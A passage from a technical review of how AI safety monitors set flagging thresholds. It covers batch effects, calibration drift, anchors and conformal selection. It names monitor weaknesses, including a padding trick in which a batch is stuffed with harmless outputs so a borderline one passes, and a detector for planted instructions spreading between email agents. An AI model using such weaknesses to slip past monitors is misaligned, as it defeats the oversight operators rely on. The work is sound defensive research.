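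The share of unsafe images mattered less when the threshold was the mean score of a single request's images. Barrios and Barrios started with VSCBench's groups of three safe and three unsafe images. Balanced accuracy for the median model fell by 1.1 points when they cut the groups to three safe and one unsafe, and by 2.3 points when they cut them to one safe and three unsafe. Every group still contained both kinds of image, which isn't guaranteed in a live service.

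Some of the error that recentring corrects comes from the wording of the prompt, and an operator can reduce that part without using neighbours. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) reworded a safety prompt in 15 ways for seven models and two benchmarks. An input's probability of "unsafe" varied across the wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, averaging the 15 scores gave more reliable probabilities, measured by log-likelihood, than applying the method from *Batch Calibration* to one prompt. Averaging takes 15 queries per input, although three wordings gave 60% of the gain over a typical single prompt. The benchmarks were 38% and 43% unsafe, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method works when unsafe inputs are rare.

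### A frozen reference and a labelled threshold

Barrios and Barrios tried two ways to stop the threshold from changing with the batch. The first, a *frozen reference*, computes the averages and scaling factors once, on a stored pool of unlabelled cases, and keeps them fixed. They drew the pool from two of the benchmarks, MSSBench embodied and MOSSBench+SIUO, and tested the method on three others.

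The frozen reference removed the dependence on the share of unsafe outputs. On MSSBench chat, the two-model average had a balanced accuracy of 74.2% when 50% of outputs were unsafe and 73.8% when 10% were. But freezing the reference lowered accuracy on the whole benchmark from 83.0% with the live batch mean to 74.1%, a loss of 8.9 points (95% interval 6.2 to 11.4). The losses on VSCBench and ASIMOV were 1.0 and 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

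Even at 10% unsafe, the frozen version did not always beat the live mean. It won on VSCBench (75.0% to 71.3%) but lost on MSSBench chat (73.8% to 75.4%) and ASIMOV (66.0% to 71.1%). A stored scale helps only if it suits the new cases. LFM2.5-VL-3B alone stayed at 79.0% on MSSBench chat but dropped from 71.8% to 61.9% on ASIMOV.

In all-unsafe batches from MSSBench chat, the frozen two-model average flagged 51.0% of the scenes, about the same as the live mean's 52.5%. The live mean missed scenes because it rises with the unsafe scores, while the frozen cut missed them because it was too high for these scenes. The frozen cut's balanced accuracy implies that it flagged only about 3% of the safe scenes. Lowering it would catch more of the unsafe ones, regardless of what else was in the batch.

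The second alternative, a *conformal threshold*, uses the scores of labelled unsafe cases. For a target miss rate of 10%, the cut goes where about a tenth of these scores fall below it. Changing the share of unsafe cases doesn't move the cut, as long as the unsafe cases stay similar. Barrios and Barrios labelled 30% of the groups of related cases in each benchmark, used them to set the cut for the two-model average, and tested it on the rest, over 200 random splits.

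| Benchmark | Conformal: unsafe missed | Conformal: safe flagged | Batch mean: unsafe missed | Batch mean: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 9.7% | 34.7% | 17.7% | 16.9% |
| MSSBench embodied | 11.0% | 79.9% | 32.9% | 40.5% |
| VSCBench | 10.0% | 52.8% | 22.6% | 25.4% |
| ASIMOV | 8.9% | 54.7% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| MOSSBench+SIUO | 9.5% | 77.6% | 40.6% | 39.0% |

The conformal threshold was the only rule tested that kept the miss rate near 10% at every prevalence. It flagged many more safe scenes to do this, because the underlying scores are no better at separating safe scenes from unsafe ones. At these rates, if 10% of MSSBench chat scenes were unsafe, only about 22% of the flagged scenes would be unsafe.

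### From scenes to AI outputs

The models in this study labelled scenes and requests, not the responses of an AI system. Barrios and Barrios also showed that a model can rank scenes correctly by risk without reliably warning of the risk in its answers. They had Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B answer the requests in 150 pairs of scenes without any safety instruction, and three AI judges decided whether each answer warned of a risk. Qwen3.5-2B's answers warned of one for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and LFM2.5-VL-3B's for about a quarter of each. Yet both models' risk scores ranked at least 92% of the pairs correctly. A high score for the scene is therefore no evidence that the answer was dangerous or that it contained a warning.

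On MSSBench chat, a rule that looks only at the length of the image's longest side labels 82.3% of the cases correctly. The two models don't seem to rely on this flaw in the benchmark, since padding every image to the same size barely changed their rankings.

The dependence on prevalence also applies to AI outputs, because a batch mean moves with the mix of high and low scores, whatever those scores describe. The percentages don't carry over, because they depend on how well an evaluator separates safe from unsafe outputs and how badly its original threshold was placed, and larger models may differ on both. Unsafe outputs may also be much rarer than 10% in ordinary traffic, in which case the batch mean would flag nearly half of the safe ones.

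### When reviewers can read only so many

A quota makes much more sense as a way to allocate reviewers' time. If reviewers can read k outputs, the expected number of unsafe ones they read is the sum of those outputs' probabilities of being unsafe. Swapping any output for a riskier one increases the sum, so they should read the k riskiest, and the evaluator only has to rank the outputs correctly.

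Suppose that 20 of a day's 2,000 outputs are unsafe and that reviewers can again read 50. Reading 50 at random would find an average of one unsafe output every two days. Reading the 50 highest-scoring outputs would find about ten a day with an evaluator like the one in the first table. The fixed threshold from that table would send reviewers 61 outputs that day, and 248 if a fifth of the outputs were unsafe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* makes the same point, that review capacity, not a target precision, determines how much a monitor can flag.

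Quotas also allow a fair comparison between detectors. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which looks for errors in AI judges' assessments of reasoning, originally set each detector's threshold to match the judge's precision on training data. Because prevalence or the scores changed in the test data, the detectors had different precisions there, and their recalls weren't comparable. The revised analysis has every detector select the same number of items. Recall also depends on the size of the quota, so the two have to be reported together. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the same system had a recall of 26% with a review budget of 1%, 44% with 5% or 10%, and 69% with 20%.

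A live quota can't be applied until the whole batch is available. For a system that handles one question at a time, *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) instead measures in advance which threshold corresponds to each budget and stores the result. An output's verdict no longer depends on the others scored with it, but the number of flags rises and falls with the share of unsafe outputs, so reviewers may get more than they can read.

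Reviewing the riskiest outputs doesn't always do the most good, since some errors are easier to fix than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared ranking outputs by risk with ranking them by the expected value of a review, using a review budget of 20%. Ranking by value lowered the paper's measure of the error remaining after repairs from 0.881 to 0.716. This advantage depends on hand-set assumptions, and shifting them by 0.2 made ranking by value slightly worse than ranking by risk.

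### "Selected" does not mean "unsafe"

The reviewers in the example get 50 outputs a day, whether none, 20 or 400 of that day's outputs are unsafe. A company that reported all 50 as unsafe would overstate the number of unsafe outputs by a factor of 2.5 on the day with 20 and understate it by a factor of eight on the day with 400. The number selected depends on the reviewers' capacity, so the company can learn about safety only from what the reviewers find.

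The distinction matters more when a flag leads directly to an action. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, a flag sends a model's chain of reasoning for repair. In the training run, repair fixed 16.1% of the wrong chains it was applied to and spoiled 76.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 83% of the flagged chains must be wrong for repair to fix as many as it spoils. If fewer than 33% of all chains are wrong, a quota that flags 40% can't reach that precision even with a perfect ranking, so repair would spoil more chains than it fixes.

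Outputs that aren't selected for review can't be assumed safe either. If 400 of 2,000 outputs are unsafe and reviewers can read only 50, at least 350 unsafe outputs remain among the 1,950 unread. That is about 18%, hardly better than the 20% in the whole batch.

A threshold that flags more items misses fewer failures, but it can still miss many. *SCOUT* (2026), a system for finding tissue in microscope slides, uses a fixed threshold to decide which slides need review. One setting sent 31.4% of the test slides to review, and 10.4% of the unflagged groups of slides still contained a failure. Reducing that rate to 2.9% required flagging 71.2% of the slides. The system's statistical bound limits undetected failures as a share of all groups, not as a share of the groups it passes.

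To estimate how many unsafe outputs a quota misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of the unselected outputs. If they read 80 and find nothing unsafe, a rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) puts the unsafe share below 3.8% with 95% confidence. Among 1,950 outputs, there could still be as many as 73 unsafe ones. Reading the 80 would take more than a day and a half of the reviewers' time.

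## Does a threshold calibrated on one set of outputs hold on another?

A fixed threshold frees an output's verdict from its neighbours, but someone still has to choose the threshold. The usual method is to score a reference set of safe outputs and pick a threshold that flags only a small share of them. With 1,000 safe outputs and a target false-positive rate of 5%, it works like this:

1. Reviewers confirm that all 1,000 outputs are safe.
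2. The evaluator scores each output on its own.
3. The operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as the threshold. If there are no ties, 50 outputs score above it.
4. The operator freezes the threshold and flags every later output that scores above it.

The conformal threshold that Barrios and Barrios tested works in much the same way, but they set it on unsafe cases to limit how many are missed. A threshold set on safe outputs needs no unsafe examples and limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit how many unsafe outputs get through.

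The verdict now depends on the reference set, just as a student's percentile on a spelling test depends on the norm group. Two reference sets can differ by chance or because they contain different kinds of output.

### How far can chance move the false-positive rate?

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove a bound on the error due to chance. Let q be the target false-positive rate, m the number of safe outputs in the reference set, and δ the accepted risk of drawing an unlucky set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-positive rate on later safe outputs is at most

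q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

With m = 1,000 safe outputs and δ = 0.05, the second term adds 4.3 percentage points, so a 5% target comes with a guarantee of only 9.3%. The term adds 13.6 points with 100 safe outputs and 1.4 points with 10,000.

The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about random samples. If u is the second term, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the sample at or below any given score is within u of the share in the whole population. At least 1 − q of the reference outputs score at or below the threshold, so at least 1 − q − u of all safe outputs do too, and at most q + u score above it.

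The inequality covers every threshold at once, so its bound is looser than necessary for any single one. If no two outputs share a score, the true false-positive rate for the threshold in the example follows a beta distribution with parameters 51 and 950. The mean rate is 5.1%, and the rate is below 6.3% with 95% probability.

These figures are long-run rates, and the number of false alarms varies from batch to batch. At a true rate of 5%, a batch of 50 safe outputs has 2.5 false alarms on average, but about 8% of these batches have none and about 10% have five or more.

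Both calculations assume that the reference outputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the later safe outputs, and that nobody used them to build the evaluator. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator could use the procedure, but they did not use it in their own experiments. A larger reference set reduces the error due to chance, but not the error that arises when the later outputs are of a different kind.

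### Testing thresholds on new data

Xiao (2026) tested a frozen threshold on AI outputs in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*. The evaluator, DonkeyRail, compares an email agent's reply with ten records the agent has retrieved, and flags replies that share too much text with them. It is meant to catch malicious instructions that spread by getting each agent to copy them into its next message. But agents also copy text legitimately, such as when a user asks for a quotation.

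Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, split equally among four tasks: acknowledgement, word-for-word quotation, paraphrase and template reuse. Xiao set each model's threshold just above its fourth-highest score, which allows at most three alerts. Neither threshold flagged any of these replies, so each model's four highest scores must have been tied. Xiao then collected another 192 legitimate replies per model for the same tasks, but with new wordings of the requests and new formats for the records. The same thresholds flagged 15 of Luna's new replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

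Chance is a poor explanation for the 69 alerts. If the new replies came from the same distribution as the old ones, each would have at most a 1 in 193 chance of scoring above all 192 calibration replies, so we would expect about one alert per model. Replies to similarly worded requests resemble one another, which makes the count more variable, but 69 is still far too many. In an earlier experiment where the calibration and test replies shared the same request templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms. Xiao changed the wordings and the record formats together, so we can't tell from this experiment which change mattered.

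Three other studies tested evaluators that score what a user sends to an AI system, not what the system produces. Weng and colleagues set thresholds for seven models using labelled images from the UnsafeBench benchmark. They then applied the thresholds to new UnsafeBench images and to a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, in which the models judge an image together with a user's request.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, also worked with images and requests. Their evaluator was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of 264 to 343 safe examples and transferred it between VSCBench and MSSBench, two of the benchmarks that Barrios and Barrios used.

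Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured false alarms on harmless prompts from real users. The table gives their results for one detector, MTK, on four language models.

| Study | What the evaluator scores | Target | False positives on new items from the same source | False positives on items from another source |
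|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | Outputs: email replies | Under 2% | 0% | 7.8% and 35.9% |
| Weng and colleagues | Inputs: images, or images with requests | 5% | 5.4–6.0% | 16.2–17.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Inputs: images with requests | 5% | 2.2–6.7% | 1.7–13.6% (VSCBench to MSSBench); 55.0–79.5% (MSSBench to VSCBench) |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Inputs: prompts | 5% | Close to 5% | 11.6–27.2% |

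The thresholds worked roughly as intended on new items from the same source but mostly failed on items from another. Weng and colleagues also tried two methods that first adjusted the scores to better estimate the probability of "unsafe". These did no better on the second benchmark, with false-positive rates of 17.4% and 19.5%.

Only Xiao's study is direct evidence about outputs, and it covers one evaluator and a set of artificial email tasks. The percentages from the other three studies are not forecasts for output evaluators. The mechanism is the same, though, because a threshold works the same way whether the scores measure prompts or replies.

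### Why the thresholds failed

The size of the reference sets doesn't fully explain the excess false alarms. UnsafeBench's training data includes about 4,800 safe images, for which the bound allows an excess of only 2 percentage points. Tehabsim and colleagues had just 200 calibration prompts and calculated that chance alone could produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most of their detectors exceeded that on real users' prompts. When they calibrated MTK on no more real users' prompts than they had used from Dolly, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold.

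The threshold set on Dolly was too low for real traffic partly because MTK's designers had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so the detector gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts. An operator who calibrates on data left over from building the evaluator risks the same mistake, even if none of the calibration items were used to build it.

The mix of safe outputs matters too, because the false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of safe output. At its default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged none of Luna's 48 acknowledgements but 37 of its 48 quotations. If a tenth of an agent's legitimate replies were quotations and the rest were acknowledgements, the false-positive rate would be about 8%. If half were quotations, it would be about 39%, even though the evaluator, the threshold and the verdict on each reply would be the same. A change in prevalence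 alone would not change the false-positive rate.

Some thresholds hold on new data because they leave a wide margin. *CARE* (2026), a study of AI-generated medical summaries, describes thresholds meant to keep a measure of omissions at 15% or less. When the researchers applied thresholds from one dataset to another, the measure stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had kept it well below 15% on their original data, and this margin was usually enough to offset the change of dataset. However, a threshold with a wide margin on one dataset may require more review than another dataset needs. The statistical guarantee also no longer applies on the new dataset, so the researchers still recommend recalibrating.

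### Repairing a threshold when the data change

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, reweighting can help. The operator weights each kind of item in the reference set by its share of the new traffic and recalculates the threshold. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests this on classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough to meet a precision target. When 30% of requests fell outside the topics a classifier could handle, precision under the old threshold dropped to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new shares raised it to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests.

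Reweighting doesn't work if the correct labels have changed while the items look the same, for example because a company has tightened its safety policy. Someone then has to label new examples. In *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating on new labels after a 5% shift of this kind restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests answered. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated classifier answered no requests.

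The most direct fix is to reset the threshold using safe items from the new source. When Zhang and colleagues did this, false-positive rates were 4.2 to 5.1% across all 16 combinations of model, layer and direction of transfer. This was almost guaranteed, because they measured the rates on the same safe examples they had used to set the thresholds. But the transferred probes caught only 6.4 to 14.4% of unsafe items on average, compared with 34.4 to 88.9% for probes trained on the new benchmark. Even with thresholds chosen using the test labels, the transferred probes caught at most 14.8%, because they no longer ranked unsafe items above safe ones and changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

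Xiao found a similar result. Luna produced 19 replies that passed a planted instruction on to two later agents. DonkeyRail caught 11 of them at its default threshold but only one at the calibrated threshold. Recalibration can therefore greatly improve the false-positive rate while making the evaluator nearly useless, so an operator should also check how many unsafe outputs it still catches.

Reviewers don't need many labels to detect a large rise in the false-positive rate. Suppose they find 100 safe outputs in a random sample of new traffic. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 5% will flag ten or more of them only about 3% of the time, compared with about 94% of the time if the true rate is 15%. The reviewers have to sample from all outputs, not just the flagged ones, and repeat the check as the traffic changes.

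### Anchors for an evaluator that drifts

The evaluator can also change while the items stay the same, for example when a company updates the model behind it. Exam boards have a similar problem when two versions of a test differ in difficulty. One solution is to include some of the same questions in both versions and use the results on those questions to convert scores from one version to the other. This is called *equating*.

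An operator of an AI evaluator can do something similar with *anchors*, which are stored outputs that the evaluator scores again in every run. Linear equating lines up the anchors' mean and standard deviation. If the anchors had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ in the old run, and have μ₁ and σ₁ in the new one, a new score x converts to

μ₀ + σ₀(x − μ₁)/σ₁.

Suppose the anchors had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in the first run, and have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20 in the second. A score of 0.70 in the second run is one standard deviation above the anchors' mean, so it converts to 0.50 on the first run's scale. If outputs fail when they score above the old threshold of 0.55, this output passes, although its unconverted score would have failed. The operator can also convert the threshold instead of the scores, which changes it from 0.55 to 0.80.

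The formula resembles a z-score, but the mean and the standard deviation come from the anchors, so an output's neighbours have no influence.

If an update changed every score by exactly the same linear formula, two anchors with different scores would be enough to recover it. Real updates don't fit one formula exactly, so the operator needs more anchors. The operator can instead reset the threshold to the same percentile of the anchors' new scores. Like a live percentile, this works after any change that keeps all outputs in the same order, but it relies on the few anchors near the threshold. With a target of 1% and 1,000 safe anchors, the threshold depends on roughly the tenth-highest score, whereas linear equating uses all 1,000.

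### How well does rescoring work?

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested both approaches on evaluators that score prompts. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal state and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probes or thresholds.

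The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, with no AUROC changing by more than 0.006. The update had shifted the scores but mostly kept their order, which is the situation anchors are meant for.

The update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next nearly eliminated the probe's false positives, but it also reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who watched only for an increase in false positives would have missed this drop.

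Shire and Kim recalibrated the thresholds using the new scores of 1,000 stored harmless prompts. In all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study, this returned the false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. They needed no new labels because they already knew the stored prompts were harmless.

Shire and Kim also checked whether a linear change in scores could explain the change in the false-positive rate. They converted each harmless prompt's old score to the new scale with a formula of the same form as linear equating, but in the opposite direction. The formula matched the measured change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons (90.5%). However, the rate had changed little in many of these, and among the 22 where it had moved, the formula came that close in 17 (77.3%). This was also not a forecast, because they calculated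 the mean and standard deviation from the same prompts whose false-positive rate they were trying to explain. Linear equating seems to be a good first approximation, but resetting the percentile is safer when the threshold is far out in the tail and there are enough anchors.

Anchors can also show that something has changed. Shire and Kim used the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores to estimate the new false-positive rate. In the first phase, this estimate caught 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught only 1.9% of the damaging changes. Routine tests that measure only how well an evaluator ranks items would therefore miss most of these failures.

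### What anchors can't correct

Anchors help with a change in the evaluator, not with a change in the outputs. In Xiao's experiment, DonkeyRail did not change, so scoring the 192 calibration replies again would have given the same scores. Equating would have left the threshold where it was, and DonkeyRail would still have flagged 35.9% of Sol's new legitimate replies. To fix that, someone would have to collect the new kinds of safe reply, check them and add them to the reference set.

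Recent live traffic could serve as the reference set without being labeled, but it contains an unknown share of unsafe outputs. A rise in that share would push the threshold up, as it does with a quota. Shire and Kim list this among the weaknesses of repairs based on live traffic.

Anchors can also mislead if an update affects some kinds of output more than others. Suppose an update adds 0.20 to the score of every output containing computer code and leaves other scores unchanged. If none of the anchors contain code, they show no drift, but a harmless piece of code that used to score 0.35 now scores 0.55 and fails at a threshold of 0.50. If half of the anchors contain code, their mean rises by 0.10. An operator who corrects only for the mean subtracts 0.10 from every score, which leaves the scores for code 0.10 too high and lets a dangerous output without code pass because its score drops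 from 0.55 to 0.45.

For this reason, anchors should resemble the outputs the operator wants to compare. Shire and Kim mention a parallel study that reset thresholds on harmless inputs after model updates. The reset restored the intended false-positive rate only when those inputs came from the same population as the ones used to validate the original threshold.

An operator who knows the kinds of output can convert the scores of each kind separately. Chen and colleagues tried a related correction on detectors that read a model's internal state at the end of its own response. The detectors had learned what safe responses look like from familiar sources, so they tended to flag harmless responses from new domains. Across six models, they wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless responses. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate linear adjustment for each cluster of similar responses, using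 labelled samples of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the harmless data from the new domains. This reduced the false-positive rate to at most 4.1%. Because the samples came from the same domains as the test data, the result doesn't show that the adjustment would work on an unsampled domain.

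## Can a batch-dependent verdict carry an error guarantee?

The thresholds in the last section limit the share of safe outputs that an evaluator flags. An operator who releases whatever passes may care more about how many of the released outputs are bad. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduced *conformal selection*, which accepts some of the outputs in a batch and limits the expected share of bad ones among them, called the *false discovery rate*. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied the method to language models, with human experts checking the outputs it doesn't accept. An output's verdict depends on the rest of its batch, so the method is a good test of whether a batch-dependent rule can be justified.

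### From raw scores to p-values

The operator first needs a *calibration set* of outputs that people have labelled good or bad. Suppose it contains 999 outputs, 200 of them unsafe, and the evaluator has given each one a raw risk score. The *conformal p-value* of a new output is

p = (1 + number of unsafe calibration outputs that score no higher than the new one) / (1 + number of calibration outputs).

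If 29 of the 200 unsafe outputs score no higher than the new one, p is 30/1,000, or 0.03. A low p-value is evidence of safety, because few unsafe outputs look as safe as this one.

A p-value of 0.03 means that a new output has at most a 3% chance of being unsafe and also getting a p-value of 0.03 or less, not that this particular output has a 3% chance of being unsafe. This follows from *exchangeability*, the assumption that each of the 1,000 outputs (the 999 and the new one) was equally likely to be the new one. Without ties, an unsafe new output gets a p-value of 0.03 or less only if it is among the 30 lowest-scoring unsafe outputs of the 1,000. The chance that the new output is one of those is at most 30 in 1,000.

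### How the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the cut

Conformal selection then applies the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, a 1995 method for testing many hypotheses at once. For a batch of m outputs and a limit α on the false discovery rate, it works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the k-th lowest with αk/m, for every k from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cut, and accept the k outputs with the lowest p-values. If there is no such k, accept nothing.

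The table compares two batches of five at a limit of 10%. Both include the output with p = 0.03, but the other four outputs have high p-values in one batch and mostly very low ones in the other.

| k | Cut (0.10 × k/5) | Weak neighbours | Strong neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | **0.03** > 0.02 | 0.001 ≤ 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.5 > 0.04 | 0.005 ≤ 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.6 > 0.06 | 0.01 ≤ 0.06 |
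| 4 | 0.08 | 0.7 > 0.08 | **0.03** ≤ 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.8 > 0.10 | 0.9 > 0.10 |

With weak neighbours, every comparison fails and the procedure accepts nothing. With strong neighbours, the largest k whose comparison succeeds is 4, so the procedure accepts four outputs, including the one with p = 0.03.

This happens because the limit applies to the unsafe share of accepted outputs. If an operator accepts every output with a p-value of at most 0.03 in a batch of five, the expected number of unsafe outputs accepted is at most 5 × 0.03, or 0.15. In the weak batch only one output qualifies, so the estimated unsafe share is 0.15/1, or 15%, which is over the limit. In the strong batch four qualify, so the estimate is 0.15/4, or 3.75%. The strong neighbours enlarge the accepted set but add no evidence that the output is safe. Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, similarly describe conformal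 selection as discarding the least promising outputs one at a time until the estimated share falls to the limit.

Two middling outputs can also depend on each other for acceptance. If the p-values are 0.03, 0.035, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the first comparison fails but the second succeeds, because 0.035 is below 0.04, so the procedure accepts both of the first two outputs. If either of them had a p-value of 0.5 instead, it would accept neither.

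Safer-looking neighbours make acceptance more likely here, the opposite of their effect under the batch mean. The effect is bounded because the cutoff for an accepted set always lies between α/m and α. In a batch of five with a 10% limit, an output with a p-value of 0.02 or less always passes and one above 0.10 never does. In a batch of 50, neighbours can change the verdict on any output with a p-value between 0.002 and 0.10.

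Someone who controls part of the batch could exploit this. Adding 95 obviously harmless outputs with p = 0.001 to the weak batch raises the cut to 0.096, so the output with p = 0.03 passes. The padded batch no longer resembles the calibration set, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### What the guarantee covers

Under exchangeability, Gui, Jin and Ren prove that the average of

(number of bad outputs accepted) / (number of outputs accepted)

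is at most α, where a batch with no accepted outputs counts as zero. The average is over random calibration sets and batches. The share in any one batch, the *false discovery proportion*, can be much higher. If nine batches in ten accept nothing and the tenth accepts a single unsafe output, the false discovery rate is 10%, even though every accepted output is unsafe.

The guarantee doesn't cover individual outputs either. In the earlier example, the two bell curves have centres two widths apart. If 20% of outputs are unsafe and the batch is very large, a 10% limit puts the cut 1.82 widths above the average safe score. The procedure then accepts 86% of the outputs, and a tenth of these are unsafe. But an output right at the cut has a 56% chance of being unsafe. It passes because most of the other accepted outputs are much safer. The procedure also accepts 43% of all the unsafe outputs, so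 an evaluator can miss many unsafe outputs even when its false discovery rate is low.

### When exchangeability fails

A change in the share of unsafe outputs breaks exchangeability. Suppose that share is 20% in the calibration set and 40% in new batches, while the score distributions for safe and unsafe outputs stay the same. The p-values are still based on the 20% share, which is half the true share in the new batches. With a large calibration set and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, the actual rate becomes about 20%.

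An operator can guard against this by dividing by one plus the number of *unsafe* calibration outputs only. The limit then holds at any prevalence, provided that new unsafe outputs resemble those in the calibration set. However, the method accepts fewer outputs. The p-value in the example rises from 30/1,000 to 30/201, or about 0.15, so a 10% limit would exclude that output whatever else was in the batch.

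Exchangeability can also fail when outputs come in groups, such as several responses to the same user. Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, extend the method to data where the groups are exchangeable with one another and so are the items within each group. Of their two versions, the one that uses random subsamples usually finds more of the good items, but its verdicts can differ between runs on the same data.

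### Is the verdict still arbitrary?

Conformal selection is easier to defend than the batch mean because the operator sets an error limit and the procedure derives the cut from it. It doesn't have to accept or flag a set number of outputs. Gui, Jin and Ren show that the cut settles at a fixed score as the batch and the calibration set grow. In a very large batch of similar traffic, replacing some outputs would therefore hardly change the verdict on another.

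But this justifies the accepted set as a whole, not the verdict on one output. In the worked example, the output has the same text, score and p-value in both batches. If the calibration set is representative, the other outputs in the batch provide no evidence about whether this one is safe. Someone whose output was held back could fairly complain that it would have passed in a batch with better outputs.

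The operator could avoid the complaint by accepting every output with a p-value below a fixed number. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) considers both this rule and the Benjamini–Hochberg cut. With a stored calibration set and an evaluator that reads each output alone, the fixed rule is separable, but it limits unsafe acceptances as a share of all outputs, not of accepted ones. With a cut of 0.03, on average at most 3% of all outputs, or 60 out of 2,000 a day, are both accepted and unsafe. Those 60 would be 4% of the accepted outputs if the rule accepted 1,500, but 60% if it accepted only 100.

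*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends limiting the total risk when there is a fixed risk budget, as in a hospital that can tolerate a certain number of bad reports a month. It recommends limiting the average risk per accepted case when only low-risk cases should get through. A doctor who wants to know how far to trust an accepted report needs this average.

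Even a limit on the error rate among accepted answers doesn't strictly require a batch-dependent verdict. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which calibrates a fixed threshold in advance using an upper confidence bound on that error rate. The bound holds with high probability instead of on average. COIN needs a margin for sampling error, so it may accept fewer answers. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for an operator who must explain individual verdicts.

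### Tests on language-model outputs

Gui, Jin and Ren tested conformal selection on questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Two language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, answered the questions, and an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The evaluator was a simple statistical model that predicted correctness from signals such as the language model's confidence and the agreement among 20 answers to the same question. Each run selected from the answers to 500 new questions, with error limits from 5% to 95%.

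Averaged over 500 runs, the share of wrong answers among those accepted stayed within the limit. With a 5% limit, the procedure's *power* (the average share of correct answers it accepted) was about 50% for LLaMA-2-13B-chat and close to zero for OPT-13B. About a quarter of LLaMA's answers were wrong, so 50% power means accepting roughly 200 of the 500 answers and sending the rest to people. Both models are old, and power would be different for newer ones, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

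For comparison, Gui, Jin and Ren asked each language model how likely its answer was to be correct, and accepted answers with a stated probability of at least one minus the limit. This rule is separable, but it exceeded the limit because the models were overconfident. It also accepted fewer of the correct answers. A calibrated fixed threshold would have been a stronger baseline.

The size of the calibration set determines the lowest possible p-value. The smallest tests had 100 labelled questions, of which 30 were for calibration, so no p-value could be below 1/31. With 500 new answers and a 5% limit, the procedure must then accept at least 323 answers or none. With 600 calibration questions, it must accept at least 17 or none. In the experiments, more labelled data raised power slightly and made the results more stable.

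*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that conformal selection tends to accept too few good items because its p-values are conservative. Trying several evaluators and keeping the one that accepts the most can offset this, but it can also break the error guarantee. Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, tested this approach on AI-written chest X-ray reports, with 400 labelled reports, 100 new ones and 500 runs, and the error rate greatly exceeded the limit. An evaluator may accept the most outputs partly because, by luck, it gave the bad calibration outputs poor scores, so choosing it because it accepts the most makes the p-values too low.

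Their alternative preserves the guarantee by choosing the evaluator separately for each new output, in a way that wouldn't change if that output swapped places with a calibration output. Another version, which trains the evaluator on all 400 labelled reports instead of reserving 150 for calibration, accepted noticeably more good reports within the same limit.

### Choosing the limit after seeing the batch

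The guarantee also requires the operator to fix the limit in advance. If a 10% limit accepts nothing and the operator raises it until enough outputs pass, the guarantee no longer holds. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) allows the operator to choose the limit after seeing the results by replacing p-values with *e-values*. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis, here that the output is bad, and averages at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. High values therefore favour acceptance. For the k outputs with the highest e-values, the estimated bad share is m/(k × the k-th highest e-value), capped at 100%.

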